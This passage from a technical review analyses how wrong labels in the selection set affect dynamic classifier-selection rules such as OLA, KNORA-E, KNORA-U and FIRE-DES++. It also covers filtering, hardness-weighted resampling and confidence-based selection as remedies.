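| 0.05 | 0.86 and 0.68 | 0.86 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.82 and 0.66 | 0.75 | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.20 | 0.74 and 0.62 | 0.56 | 59% | 23% | 18% |

OLA's choice is unreliable even with clean labels. The gap between the two classifiers is less than one standard deviation, and OLA picks the better one only 82 per cent of the time if it breaks ties at random. If each classifier is as accurate on the input as on its neighbours, the selected answer is right 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for always using the better classifier. The small neighbourhood therefore lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. Wrong labels lower it by a further 0.6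 points at ρ = 0.05, 1.1 at 0.10 and 2.4 at 0.20.

A larger pool makes the problem worse. Among 99 independent classifiers with a local accuracy of 0.7, about eight will label all seven neighbours correctly by luck. OLA can't distinguish them from a classifier whose local accuracy really is that high.

This may be why the rules that keep several classifiers tend to do better even without added noise. In the 30-dataset comparison by Cruz and colleagues, META-DES averaged 83.2 per cent accuracy, KNORA-U 81.7 and KNORA-E 80.4. OLA, LCA and MCB scored between 79.5 and 79.9. Seven-nearest-neighbour classification, which needs no pool, scored 77.4. The comparison did not include a static vote.

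The factor 1 − 2ρ applies to two classes. With c classes, a classifier that errs on a mislabeled example counts as correct only if it predicts the same wrong class as the label. If its errors fall evenly over the wrong classes, the factor is 1 − ρc/(c − 1). For ten classes at ρ = 0.10, this is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for two classes.

### Noise that changes the order

Under class-dependent noise, the better classifier can score lower even on average. Suppose 18 per cent of true As are labelled B and 2 per cent of true Bs are labelled A, as in the earlier example, and a large neighbourhood is split equally between the two classes. One classifier mislabels 20 per cent of the As and no Bs, so its true accuracy is 0.90. Another mislabels 15 per cent of the Bs and no As, for a true accuracy of 0.925. Measured against the noisy labels, their expected scores are 0.836 and 0.828. The less accurate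 classifier scores higher because it mistakes As for Bs, which is also the more common error in the labels. A larger neighbourhood would make this result more certain.

Boundary noise harms selection by raising the rate of wrong labels near the border. At the 40 per cent rate given for that region in the first section's table, the ratio in the seven-neighbour example falls from 0.97 to 0.18, and the choice of classifier becomes close to random.

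Selection can also help most on those inputs. Cruz and colleagues grouped test examples by the share of their seven neighbours that belonged to a different class. When the share was below 0.4, the nearest-neighbour classifier did best. At about 0.7, its accuracy was around 5 per cent, while META-DES and KNORA-U were right more than half the time. Because dynamic selection's advantage over a neighbour vote comes from inputs near the border, the average corruption rate can understate the threat to it.

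### Why KNORA-E is fragile and KNORA-U is only diluted

A base classifier that correctly predicts the true classes of all seven neighbours passes KNORA-E's full test only if all seven recorded labels are also correct. If each label is wrong independently with probability ρ, the chance of this is (1 − ρ)⁷, which is 0.70 at ρ = 0.05, 0.48 at 0.10 and 0.21 at 0.20. At a 10 per cent noise rate, even the best possible classifier therefore fails the full test for more than half of all inputs. A vote among seven neighbours that truly belong to one class is still correct with three wrong labels, but one wrong label is enough to make the best classifier fail KNORA-E's full test.

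The outcome then depends on the rest of the pool. Suppose it has 100 independent classifiers, each with a local accuracy of 0.9. If all seven labels are right, about 48 classifiers pass. If one label is wrong, a classifier passes only if it classifies the other six neighbours correctly and the mislabelled one incorrectly, which has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1. About five classifiers pass, each because it misclassified a point close to the input.

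The fallback of repeatedly dropping the farthest neighbour helps less than it might seem to. DESlib's *k-Nearest Oracle-Eliminate (KNORA-E)* explains that this is equivalent to counting outwards from the nearest neighbour until the classifier's first miss. The rule selects the classifiers with the highest count. For a classifier that is truly right everywhere, the count stops at the nearest wrong label, so the average count is 5.7 out of seven at ρ = 0.05, 4.7 at 0.10 and 3.2 at 0.20.

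A classifier that errs on the mislabelled neighbour but is right about all the nearer ones gets a higher count than the perfect classifier and replaces it. The nearest neighbour is mislabelled with probability ρ, and then any classifier that matches the wrong label beats every classifier that predicts the true class. The fallback works well only when no classifier matches the wrong label. If none matches it at the nearest neighbour, all the counts are zero and the whole pool votes.

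KNORA-U gives each classifier one vote for every neighbour whose recorded label it matches. One wrong label therefore takes a vote from each classifier that is right about that neighbour and, with two classes, gives a vote to each classifier that is wrong about it. Walmsley attributes the rule's resilience to the fact that a competent classifier stays in the vote as long as it matches at least one recorded label.

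However, KNORA-U barely selects. A classifier with a local accuracy of 0.7 misclassifies all seven neighbours for only about 2 in 10,000 inputs, so almost the entire pool votes every time. With clean labels, classifiers with local accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 get 6.3 and 4.9 votes on average, a ratio of 1.29. At ρ = 0.10, they get 5.7 and 4.6, a ratio of 1.24. As noise increases, the weights become more equal and KNORA-U becomes more like a static vote. Much of its robustness may be that of the static vote, so a test of KNORA-U needs to compare it with a static vote of the same pool.

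### A learned judge sees the same wrong labels

Cruz and colleagues designed META-DES partly because mislabelled neighbours mislead rules that rely on local accuracy alone. They argue that if one of its five kinds of evidence fails, the others can compensate. This is only partly true under label noise, because three of the five come from the same seven neighbours and one wrong label affects them all. A fourth depends on the labels of other examples. Only the fifth, the base classifier's confidence in its own answer, needs no label from the selection set.

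Wrong labels also affect the judge's training. In the example given by Cruz and colleagues, 200 labelled examples and 100 base classifiers give the judge 20,000 training cases. In a two-class problem, a single wrong label reverses whether each of the 100 classifiers is marked right or wrong on that example. At ρ = 0.05, about ten wrong labels produce about 1,000 wrong training cases, in blocks of 100 rather than scattered at random.

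The judge trains only on examples where the pool's consensus is below 70 per cent. Boundary noise is more common among these examples than elsewhere because the base classifiers tend to disagree most near the border, but symmetric noise is not.

Still, the judge has one advantage over a fixed formula. Its training examples also have neighbours with noisy labels, so it can learn how far to rely on them. KNORA-E rejects a classifier for a single miss at any noise rate, whereas a trained judge could learn that one miss is weak evidence. Symmetric noise with two classes also leaves the more likely verdict for each pairing unchanged for any ρ below one half, so with enough independent examples the judge would still learn the right decisions.

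This method needs extra data. In the META-DES experiments, one quarter of each dataset trained the pool, one trained the judge, one served as the selection set and one as the test set.

### Choices open to the builder

The usual choice of seven neighbours comes from comparisons on data without added label noise. In the example with local accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, OLA would need 9 neighbours at ρ = 0.05, 12 at 0.10 and 22 at 0.20 to be as reliable as it is with seven clean ones. For the expected gap to reach two standard deviations, it would need 30 neighbours with clean labels and 50 at ρ = 0.10.

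In a selection set of 200 examples, 50 neighbours are a quarter of the data, so the score hardly measures local accuracy. More neighbours therefore help only if the selection set is large enough to keep them close to the input. They don't help KNORA-E's full test, because the chance that every label is right falls as neighbours are added. At ρ = 0.05, it falls from 70 per cent with 7 neighbours to 46 per cent with 15.

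A separate selection set is well worth the loss of training data when the base classifiers can memorise labels, as deep trees and single-nearest-neighbour classifiers do. It matters less for linear classifiers, whose boundaries can't enclose a single mislabelled example. DESlib sets aside half of the data for selection by default, but only if it trains the pool itself. Users who supply a trained pool also have to supply new examples for selection.

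Bagging can avoid the split. Each member's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples, so the builder can score the member using only neighbours it did not train on. With seven neighbours, fewer than three are usable per member on average. Raising that average to seven takes about 19 neighbours.

Softer rules limit the effect of any one label. In *Local Classifier Weighting by Quadratic Programming*, Cevikalp and Polikar use local accuracy to weight the classifiers' outputs instead of simply keeping or rejecting each classifier. The DES-P rule falls between weighting and elimination. As *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020) explains, it keeps every base classifier whose local accuracy is higher than random guessing, which with two classes means classifying at least four of seven neighbours correctly.

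That threshold suits symmetric noise, because ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a is above one half exactly when a is. At ρ = 0.10, a classifier with a local accuracy of 0.9 still passes 98 per cent of the time, and one with a local accuracy of 0.3 passes 18 per cent, up from 13 per cent with clean labels.

DESlib also has an option, off by default, that sends easy inputs to a nearest-neighbour classifier and uses dynamic selection only where the neighbourhood looks difficult. This fits the finding that nearest neighbours do best on easy inputs, but the option offers little protection against wrong labels near the border between classes. The next section tests another approach, which is to remove suspicious labels from the selection set before using it.

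### When choosing per input pays at all

Even with clean labels, dynamic selection doesn't always beat a static vote. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren compared KNORA-E with a static vote of the same ten linear classifiers on nine datasets, and KNORA-E was more accurate on four. It gained 7.4 and 6.5 points on two artificial datasets with curved class borders, but lost 6.2 points on an image segmentation task and 2.2 on handwritten digits. Choosing classifiers locally can help a lot when the classifiers are linear and the border is curved, but it had little to add on most of the real datasets.

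Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, look for a way to know in advance whether dynamic ensembling will help. They study regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Their new data differ from the training data, for example because they come from another place or period. They divide the inputs into eight regions and compare two ways of weighting a pool of five models: the same weights in every region, or a separate set for each.

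Their test uses 205 labelled examples from the new data. It fits both kinds of weights on four fifths of them, measures the errors on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every example has been held out. The average difference between the two errors is an estimate of the gain from regional weights. Across 12 combinations of dataset and shift, the rank correlation between this estimate and the gain on separate test data was 0.98. It fell to 0.83 when Zhou and Lin added four more combinations.

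Simpler indicators did much worse. When Zhou and Lin measured the errors on the same examples that had set the weights, the correlation was only 0.36. Disagreement among the models had a correlation of 0.02 with the gain, so a diverse pool is no evidence that local choice will help. In simulations, regional weights began to help somewhere between 128 and 256 labelled examples.

Zhou and Lin also built a selector that keeps the static weights unless a more flexible method is clearly better on held-out labels. In 12 new runs, it never did worse than the static weights. It switched to a more flexible method twice, reducing the error by 11 and 16 per cent. It also rejected one candidate whose error would have been more than 30 times that of the static weights.

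None of these experiments involved wrong labels or classification, so the figures don't apply directly here. But regional weights did worse than static ones on some datasets, even though each region had about 26 of the 205 labels, nearly four times as many as a seven-neighbour rule uses.

A builder can run the same kind of check for classification by comparing dynamic selection with a static vote on labelled examples used neither to train the pool nor in the selection set. Under symmetric noise with two classes, wrong labels shrink the measured advantage but don't reverse it on average. Suppose only selection is right on 6 per cent of inputs and only the vote is right on 4 per cent, so selection's true advantage is 2 points. For the expected advantage to be twice its standard error, the check needs about 1,000 examples if the labels are clean, 1,200 if ρ = 0.05, 1,600 if ρ = 0.10 and 2,800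 if ρ = 0.20. With a few hundred noisy labels, a builder could confirm only a much larger advantage.

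## Testing neighbour-based selection on noisy labels, with and without cleaning

When selection uses only seven neighbours, wrong selection labels should harm OLA, LCA and KNORA-E more than KNORA-U. Walmsley tested these four rules in a 2020 thesis, and Walmsley, Cavalcanti, Sabourin and Cruz published an article with the same title in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

The thesis used 64 two-class datasets that Cruz, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) had chosen for *FIRE-DES++*, a paper on a cleaning method discussed below. The datasets are mostly small and unbalanced. Their median size is about 320 examples, and in 41 of them the larger class has more than nine times as many examples as the smaller.

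For each dataset, Walmsley

1. flipped each training label with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and left the test labels alone;
2. trained 100 perceptrons, simple classifiers that each draw one straight border, by bagging;
3. used the same corrupted training data as the selection set, with seven neighbours;
4. compared each selection rule with a static vote of the same 100 perceptrons.

Wrong labels could therefore do harm both in training and in selection. Reusing the training data matters less with perceptrons than with deep trees.

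Walmsley measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent however rare one class is, so a classifier can't do well by always predicting the larger class.

### Selection against a static vote

The table shows the number of datasets, out of 64, on which each rule won, tied and lost against the static vote, with the p-value in brackets.

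| Rule | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 32–4–28 (0.02) | 36–0–28 (0.21) | 23–0–41 (0.96) | 18–0–46 (>0.99) | 13–0–51 (>0.99) |
| LCA | 18–4–42 (>0.99) | 12–0–52 (>0.99) | 7–0–57 (>0.99) | 7–0–57 (>0.99) | 5–0–59 (>0.99) |
| KNORA-E | 32–9–23 (0.02) | 22–0–42 (0.93) | 18–0–46 (>0.99) | 13–0–51 (>0.99) | 7–0–57 (>0.99) |
| KNORA-U | 26–29–9 (0.004) | 48–5–11 (<0.001) | 48–1–15 (<0.001) | 44–1–19 (<0.001) | 30–0–34 (0.40) |

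The p-values come from a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to datasets where the two methods differ more. A value below 0.05 means selection was significantly better than the vote. A value above 0.95 means the vote was significantly better, because the p-value for the opposite claim is one minus the value shown. Values in between are inconclusive.

Without added noise, OLA, KNORA-E and KNORA-U all beat the static vote. At 10 per cent noise, OLA and KNORA-E had lost their advantage, but the vote was not yet significantly better than either. At 20 per cent, it was better than both. KNORA-U stayed ahead of the vote up to 30 per cent noise and was level with it at 40 per cent.

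Walmsley did not test any noise rate between 0 and 10 per cent, so the thesis doesn't show whether OLA and KNORA-E are still worth using at 5 per cent.

### How much the ranks hide

The thesis reports ranks and win counts but no AUC values. For each dataset, Walmsley ranked 25 methods: the static vote and six versions of each of the four rules. The static vote's average rank improved steadily as label noise increased, from 13.3 with no added noise to 6.4 at 40 per cent.

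The vote's accuracy almost certainly fell. In a related experiment on 19 other datasets, *An Ensemble Generation Method Based on Instance Hardness* (Walmsley, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2018) found that the average accuracy of 50 bagged perceptrons fell from 78.6 to 67.7 per cent over the same range of noise. A method's rank can improve while its accuracy falls if its competitors' accuracy falls faster. The thesis doesn't give enough information to calculate the loss A(0) − A(ρ) or the margins of KNORA-U's 48 wins at 10 per cent noise, which could be five points or a tenth of a point.

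The p-values also make the results look more certain than they are. The test treats the 64 datasets as independent, but 46 of them come from just three original collections (ecoli, glass and yeast), with the classes grouped in different ways. A rule that happens to suit the yeast data can get up to 14 wins from that collection alone.

Walmsley also made no correction for testing several rules at once. With four rules, a cautious threshold would be a p-value below 0.0125. Without added noise, KNORA-U meets that threshold, but OLA and KNORA-E don't. The evidence for their advantage on clean labels was therefore weak, so its disappearance at 10 per cent noise is weak evidence of a sudden collapse. The steady fall in KNORA-E's wins, from 32 to 22 to 18, is better evidence that noise harms it.

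### Why KNORA-U pulled ahead of the vote

Without added noise, KNORA-U behaved much like a static vote, tying with it on 29 of the 64 datasets. This is expected, because KNORA-U lets almost every classifier vote. At 10 per cent noise, however, it tied on only five datasets and beat the static vote on 48.

Walmsley's explanation is that KNORA-U rarely discards a good classifier. That fits its lead over KNORA-E but doesn't explain its lead over a static vote, which discards no classifiers. Some aspect of KNORA-U's weighting must have become more useful as the noise increased.

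A likely reason is that noise makes the perceptrons differ more in quality. In the 19-dataset experiment, a single perceptron lost 5.8 points of accuracy at 10 per cent noise, and its results varied more between repeats on every dataset. A noisy pool probably contains some very poor classifiers, and KNORA-U gives them fewer votes. Wrong selection labels shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad classifiers, but it remains large enough for KNORA-U to favour the good ones.

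If this is right, much of the benefit may come from spotting members that perform poorly everywhere. A vote weighted by each member's accuracy on the whole selection set could also do that, and would depend much less on any single label. Walmsley did not include such a vote, but a builder could easily add one as a control.

### Filtering the selection set

If wrong selection labels are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to remove them first. The standard method is edited nearest neighbours (ENN), which Wilson proposed in 1972. It

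1. finds the k nearest neighbours of each example in the selection set, leaving out the example itself;
2. takes the majority label of those neighbours;
3. removes the example if its own label is different.

Walmsley reports an earlier study by Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti on 30 datasets without added noise. Combining the filter with a distance measure that favours neighbours far from the other class significantly improved seven of ten selection rules.

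With three neighbours and two classes, the filter removes a correctly labelled example if at least two of the neighbours carry the other label. In a pure region, where all the neighbours truly belong to the example's class, this happens with probability 3ρ²(1 − ρ) + ρ³. The table gives the share of correctly labelled examples that the filter removes.

| Neighbours truly of the example's class | Clean labels | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
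|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0% | 9.3% | 17% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 100% | 91% | 83% | 70% |

In a pure region at ρ = 0.10, the filter removes 97.2 per cent of the wrong labels and only 2.8 per cent of the correct ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 10 to about 0.3 per cent. Even at ρ = 0.20, it falls from 20 to about 3 per cent.

Near a border, the filter is much less selective. It also removes most examples of a rare class whose members are scattered among the other class, even if every label is correct. Cruz and colleagues therefore used a version that never removes an example labelled as the smaller class. This protects the rare class on clean data but has a serious side effect when labels are wrong.

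### How FIRE-DES++ works

A classifier can score well in a neighbourhood without knowing where the class border is. If five of the seven neighbours belong to class A, a classifier that answers A everywhere gets five of them right. FIRE-DES++ tries to exclude such classifiers. It

1. filters the selection set with the version of ENN that protects the smaller class;
2. builds each input's neighbourhood from equal numbers of the nearest examples recorded in each class;
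3. finds every pair of neighbours with different labels, which Cruz and colleagues call "frienemies";
4. discards any classifier that does not label both members of at least one pair correctly, unless that would discard the whole pool;
5. applies an ordinary selection rule, such as OLA or KNORA-E, to the remaining classifiers.

Cruz and colleagues measured how much each step contributed on the 64 datasets, without added noise. These averages cover eight selection rules.

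| Steps used | Mean AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.61 |
| Pruning by pairs | 81.18 |
| Equal neighbours | 81.37 |
| Filter | 82.13 |
| Filter and pruning | 82.70 |
| All three | 82.95 |

The filter alone gave about two thirds of the total gain, and the full method was not significantly better than the filter alone in a rank-based test. Anyone trying FIRE-DES++ on fairly clean data could start with the filter and check whether the rest of the method improves the results.

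With all three steps, KNORA-E averaged 85.2 per cent. Ordinary bagging averaged 78.4, while Random Balance, a static ensemble designed for unbalanced data, averaged 85.4. Much of the gain over bagging may therefore come from better treatment of the rare class, which doesn't require dynamic selection.

Walmsley's results without added noise agree. FIRE-DES++ with KNORA-E ranked first of the 25 methods, and FIRE-DES++ with KNORA-U ranked second.

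Noise quickly removed this lead. At 10 per cent noise, FIRE-DES++ significantly beat the static vote only when combined with KNORA-U, winning on 33 datasets and losing on 31. The difference was still significant because its wins tended to be larger than its losses. At 20 per cent, no version of the published method beat the vote. With OLA, it lost on 51 of the 64 datasets, which was worse than OLA did alone.

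### Resampling by hardness

A filter has to decide once and for all whether to keep each example. Walmsley and colleagues proposed a softer method for building the pool, called Bagging-IH, where IH stands for "instance hardness". The hardness of an example, h(x), is the share of its k nearest neighbours whose labels differ from its own, with k = 5 in their experiments. When bagging draws its random samples, it picks each of the n training examples with a probability proportional to

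1/n + 1 − h(x).

An example's weight is slightly above 1 if all its neighbours agree with it and 1/n if they all disagree, which still leaves it a small chance of being drawn.

In a pure region with two classes, a correctly labelled example disagrees with a share ρ of its neighbours on average, and a mislabelled one with a share 1 − ρ. If the small term 1/n is ignored, the expected share of wrong labels in a sample is

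ρ² / [ρ² + (1 − ρ)²].

This is 0.3 per cent at ρ = 0.05, 1.2 per cent at 0.10 and 5.9 per cent at 0.20. Where the neighbours are evenly split between the classes, right and wrong labels get the same average weight, so resampling does not reduce the share of wrong labels.

Walmsley and colleagues tested Bagging-IH on 19 datasets with clean test labels and 20 repeats of five-fold cross-validation. The pools contained 50 perceptrons each.

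| Method | Accuracy, no added noise | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single perceptron | 69.9% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Bagging | 78.6% | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| Bagging-IH | 78.0% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

At 20 per cent noise, Bagging-IH lost about one point, ordinary bagging three, and the single perceptron more than eleven. Bagging-IH was significantly better than bagging at 10 and 20 per cent noise. Without added noise, bagging was slightly ahead, but not significantly. A builder who suspects that a tenth of the labels are wrong could use Bagging-IH, a simple change to the pool that needs no dynamic selection.

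In the thesis, Walmsley applied the same idea to the selection set and called it Multiple-Set Dynamic Selection (MSDS). The method

1. draws 50 samples from the selection set, using the hardness weights;
2. runs the chosen selection rule separately with each sample, which gives 50 answers for each input;
3. takes a majority vote of the 50 answers.

As a control, Walmsley also drew 50 samples with equal weights. Another version combined MSDS with the equal neighbours and pruning of FIRE-DES++ but left out the ENN filter, because the resampling was meant to replace it.

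The table gives average ranks among the 25 methods, where lower is better. The static vote had an average rank of 12.5 at 10 per cent noise and 10.4 at 20 per cent.

| Treatment | OLA, 10% | KNORA-E, 10% | KNORA-U, 10% | OLA, 20% | KNORA-E, 20% | KNORA-U, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Equal-weight samples | 10.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
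| Hardness-weighted samples (MSDS) | 9.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| FIRE-DES++ with its filter | 17.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| Equal neighbours, pruning, equal-weight samples | 15.7 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Equal neighbours, pruning, MSDS | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

KNORA-E gained the most from resampling. Even equal-weight samples helped it, probably because each sample leaves out over a third of the wrong labels, so the same mislabelled neighbour no longer affects every answer. With hardness weights, KNORA-E significantly beat the static vote at 10 per cent noise, winning on 42 datasets and losing on 20. OLA with hardness weights also beat the vote, winning on 40 and losing on 24. At 20 per cent noise, neither method was significantly better than the vote.

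The finding that only KNORA-U survives 10 per cent noise therefore applies to the plain rules. OLA and KNORA-E are worth considering again once the selection set is cleaner.

MSDS alone did not improve KNORA-U, and at 10 per cent noise plain KNORA-U was significantly better. But with equal neighbours and pruning added, KNORA-U with MSDS ranked first at both 10 and 20 per cent noise. This combination beat the static vote on 54 datasets and lost on six at 10 per cent noise, and at 20 per cent it won on 44 and lost on 20.

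It significantly beat plain KNORA-U only at the lower of these two rates. At 20 per cent it won on 34 datasets and lost on 29 (p = 0.13), which is a weak reason to run the selection rule 50 times for each input. Using ten samples takes less computation and worked about as well as using 50, and the same method won at both rates.

### What went wrong with FIRE-DES++

Walmsley says FIRE-DES++ declines partly because the ENN filter is ill-suited to randomly scattered errors. Taking equal numbers of neighbours from each class can also, by Walmsley's account, bring in mislabelled examples, and pruning can then discard good classifiers.

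The filter is unlikely to cause the harm by removing too many correct examples, because in a pure region it removes only 2.8 per cent of them at ρ = 0.10. The ranks also suggest that the other two steps are responsible. Without the filter, adding equal neighbours and pruning to equal-weight samples worsened OLA's rank from 10.5 to 15.7 at 10 per cent noise and from 9.5 to 17.1 at 20 per cent. KNORA-U's rank worsened from 8.9 to 10.5 and from 7.6 to 10.7 at the same noise levels. The two steps harmed KNORA-E only slightly, but it was already doing badly.

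These steps are so sensitive to wrong labels because one class is much smaller than the other. A dataset of median size and balance in this study has about 255 training examples, with about 25 in the smaller class. With noise at ρ = 0.10, around half of the examples labelled as the smaller class don't belong there, as in the earlier example with 90 and 10 examples.

For an input deep inside the larger class, seven ordinary neighbours would include 0.7 wrong labels on average. With equal numbers of neighbours from each class, three or four of the seven must carry the smaller class's label. If the labels are clean, these neighbours come from across the true border, and a classifier with the correct border labels them correctly. If the labels are noisy, the nearest ones are likely to be mislabelled members of the larger class, so nearly half of the neighbourhood can be wrong.

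The pruning step then makes matters worse. A classifier that correctly assigns all seven neighbours to the larger class does not match both labels of any pair, so FIRE-DES++ discards it. The method keeps only classifiers that assign at least one of the mislabelled neighbours to the wrong class, so their borders run through a region where there is no real border between the classes.

A good filter would prevent this by removing the mislabelled examples first, but the filter in FIRE-DES++ never removes an example recorded in the smaller class. When one example in ten truly belongs to that class and the noise is symmetric, 90 per cent of the mislabelled examples are recorded there, so the filter cannot remove them.

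The next table gives the calculated share of wrong labels among the examples recorded in the smaller class, if that class really makes up 10 per cent of the data. The calculation is for two well-separated classes and filters that use three neighbours.

| Treatment of the selection set | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| ENN that protects the smaller class | 32% | 50% | 69% |
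| Hardness-weighted samples | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| ENN that can remove either class | 0.3% | 3% | 21% |

These figures fit the ranks well if Walmsley ran the protective version of the filter. FIRE-DES++ with its filter ranked close to the version without it, and hardness-weighted samples brought a large improvement.

It is unclear which version of the filter Walmsley's experiments used. Walmsley followed the method of Cruz and colleagues closely and thanks Cruz for help with the FIRE-DES++ experiments, which suggests the protective version. However, the thesis prints the ordinary algorithm, which can remove examples of either class. If the experiments used the ordinary version, the most likely explanation is that the rare classes were scattered, so the filter removed many of their true members.

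The two possibilities lead to different advice. A builder can tell them apart by flipping some known labels and counting how many the filter removes from each recorded class. Either way, equal neighbours and pruning are risky unless the smaller class's labels are fairly clean. The problem should be much milder on balanced data, because mislabelled examples would be only a share ρ of each recorded class. Walmsley's thesis doesn't test this, because all its datasets had at least 1.8 times as many examples in one class as in the other.

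Equal neighbours and pruning helped KNORA-U once MSDS had cleaned the selection set, but OLA did better without them at 20 per cent noise. This is probably because KNORA-U keeps nearly every classifier and can benefit from having the worst ones removed, while OLA already picks only one.

### Label-error detectors

ENN and hardness weights both judge a label by its neighbours alone. Other detectors ask whether a trained model finds the label plausible. The best-known method is Confident Learning, by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang. In the form that Ali and colleagues used as their baseline, it

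1. splits the data into parts and predicts the class probabilities for each part with a model trained on the others;
2. subtracts the highest probability given to any other class from the probability of the recorded label;
3. treats the labels with the lowest results as the most suspicious.

Ali and colleagues asked whether a program could choose the right detector for each dataset. They combined eight detectors, including Confident Learning, three others based on model confidence, and one that checks whether an example's label differs from those of its 15 nearest neighbours. A small neural network takes 19 properties of a dataset, such as its class balance and number of features, and outputs a weight for each detector.

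On eight test datasets with added boundary noise, this adaptive ensemble only matched Confident Learning on average. It did better on DryBean and on ClinVarArt, a dataset of genetic variants, and worse on Chess and Magic. On Adult, which method did better depended on the noise rate. Ali and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, in which no single detector was best on all datasets. An ensemble of detectors is therefore worth trying, but so far there is little reason to prefer it to Confident Learning, which is simpler.

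The test is hard to apply to dynamic selection, partly because one of its two scores, F1, requires knowing exactly how many labels are wrong, which a builder can only estimate. Another reason is that Ali and colleagues measured how many wrong labels the detectors found but did not train a classifier or run a selection rule on the cleaned data. A detector that finds many errors could still harm selection if its false alarms fall mostly on a rare class.

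The added noise was also unusual, because one logistic regression selected the labels to flip and the baseline used another to find them. At low noise rates, many of the flipped labels match the first model's predictions, which makes them hard to detect. At higher rates, the procedure also flips labels that originally matched those predictions, and these flips are easier to detect. This may partly explain why detection improved as the noise rate rose. Results at 5 or 10 per cent noise could look quite different if the errors came from human annotators.

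Having someone check the suspicious labels in a selection set is usually better than deleting those examples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 100 examples, of which 60 are mislabelled. Deleting all the flagged examples removes 40 correctly labelled ones and leaves 40 wrong labels among 900, or 4.4 per cent. Checking and correcting them by hand keeps all 1,000 examples and leaves 40 wrong labels, or 4 per cent.

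The difference between 4.4 and 4 per cent is small, but the 40 good examples may matter a great deal. Detectors tend to flag cases near the border between classes and members of rare classes, and dynamic selection needs those examples to judge which classifiers are right on similar cases. If the smaller class starts with only 25 examples, checking every label recorded in that class takes less than an hour or two and corrects most of the errors that misled FIRE-DES++.

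## Selecting by the classifiers' own confidence at 5 per cent corruption

Even with a cleaned selection set, a neighbour-based rule relies on a few labels for each input. A rule can instead compare how confident the classifiers are about the input itself, which requires no neighbours. Lassance and De Bock proposed two such rules in March 2026. Their rules still use validation labels, but only to rank the classifiers and set one threshold for the whole dataset.

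### What the robustness score measures

The rules need classifiers that give each class a probability and predict the class with the highest. If p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest, the robustness of the prediction is

(p₁ − p₂)/p₁.

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a robustness of 0.18, and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 give 0.81.

In the seminar slides *Robustness Quantification*, De Bock (2025) describes robustness as the size of the largest set of models around the classifier that all make the same prediction. Lassance and De Bock measure size by comparing the classifier's probabilities with those of an alternative model. For each combination of features and class, they divide the alternative's probability by the classifier's, and then they divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest.

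An alternative model can change the prediction only if it makes the second class at least as probable as the first, so this ratio must be at least p₁/p₂. That minimum is 1.22 for probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 5.33 for 0.80 and 0.15. The robustness score, 1 − p₂/p₁, expresses the same minimum on a scale from 0 to 1.

Calculating the score doesn't involve changing the training labels or retraining the classifier. A high score means that the classifier's probabilities could be far off without changing its answer, but the classifier might still give a different answer after training on different labels.

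With two classes, the score equals 2 − 1/p₁, so it ranks predictions in the same order as p₁, the highest probability. With more classes, the score also depends on the second-highest probability. A top probability of 0.50 gives a score of 0.10 if the next class has 0.45, but 0.80 if the next class has 0.10.

Label noise can raise or lower the score. Suppose an input belongs to its likelier class with probability 0.95. An ideal learner trained on two-class data with symmetric noise would estimate this probability as 0.905 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.77 at ρ = 0.20, so its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.70 respectively. A classifier that has memorised a wrong label nearby may instead give the wrong class a probability close to 1, which would bring its score close to the maximum.

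An earlier measure, from *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025), applied to generative classifiers, which model the features as well as the class. The new score needs only class probabilities, so it also works for boosted trees and random forests. Lassance and De Bock tested the score by discarding the least robust predictions first and measuring accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose for every type of classifier, but at different rates. On one dataset, the random forest was initially less accurate than the boosted trees but overtook them once about 20 per cent of each classifier's predictions had been discarded. The same score can therefore correspond to different accuracies for different classifiers.

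### When to switch to the second-best classifier

Both rules use only two classifiers from the pool. They

1. rank the classifiers by validation accuracy and keep the best, M₁, and the second best, M₂;
2. calculate the robustness of both classifiers' predictions, r₁ and r₂, for each validation example;
3. choose a threshold t for the ratio r₂/r₁;
4. use M₂ for a new input if r₂/r₁ is above t, and M₁ otherwise.

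Suppose M₁ assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to its two most likely classes, and M₂ assigns 0.80 and 0.15 to its own. The ratio is (0.45/0.55)/(0.15/0.80), or about 4.4, so M₂ labels the input if the threshold is 3, and M₁ labels it if the threshold is 6.

RS-D (D for "direct") picks the threshold that gives the combined system the highest validation accuracy. RS-I ("indirect") compares M₁ and M₂ only on the validation examples above each possible threshold and picks the threshold where M₂'s accuracy exceeds M₁'s by the most. An invented example shows the difference.

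| Validation examples above the threshold | M₁ correct | M₂ correct | Extra correct answers | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 219 | 9 | 3 points |
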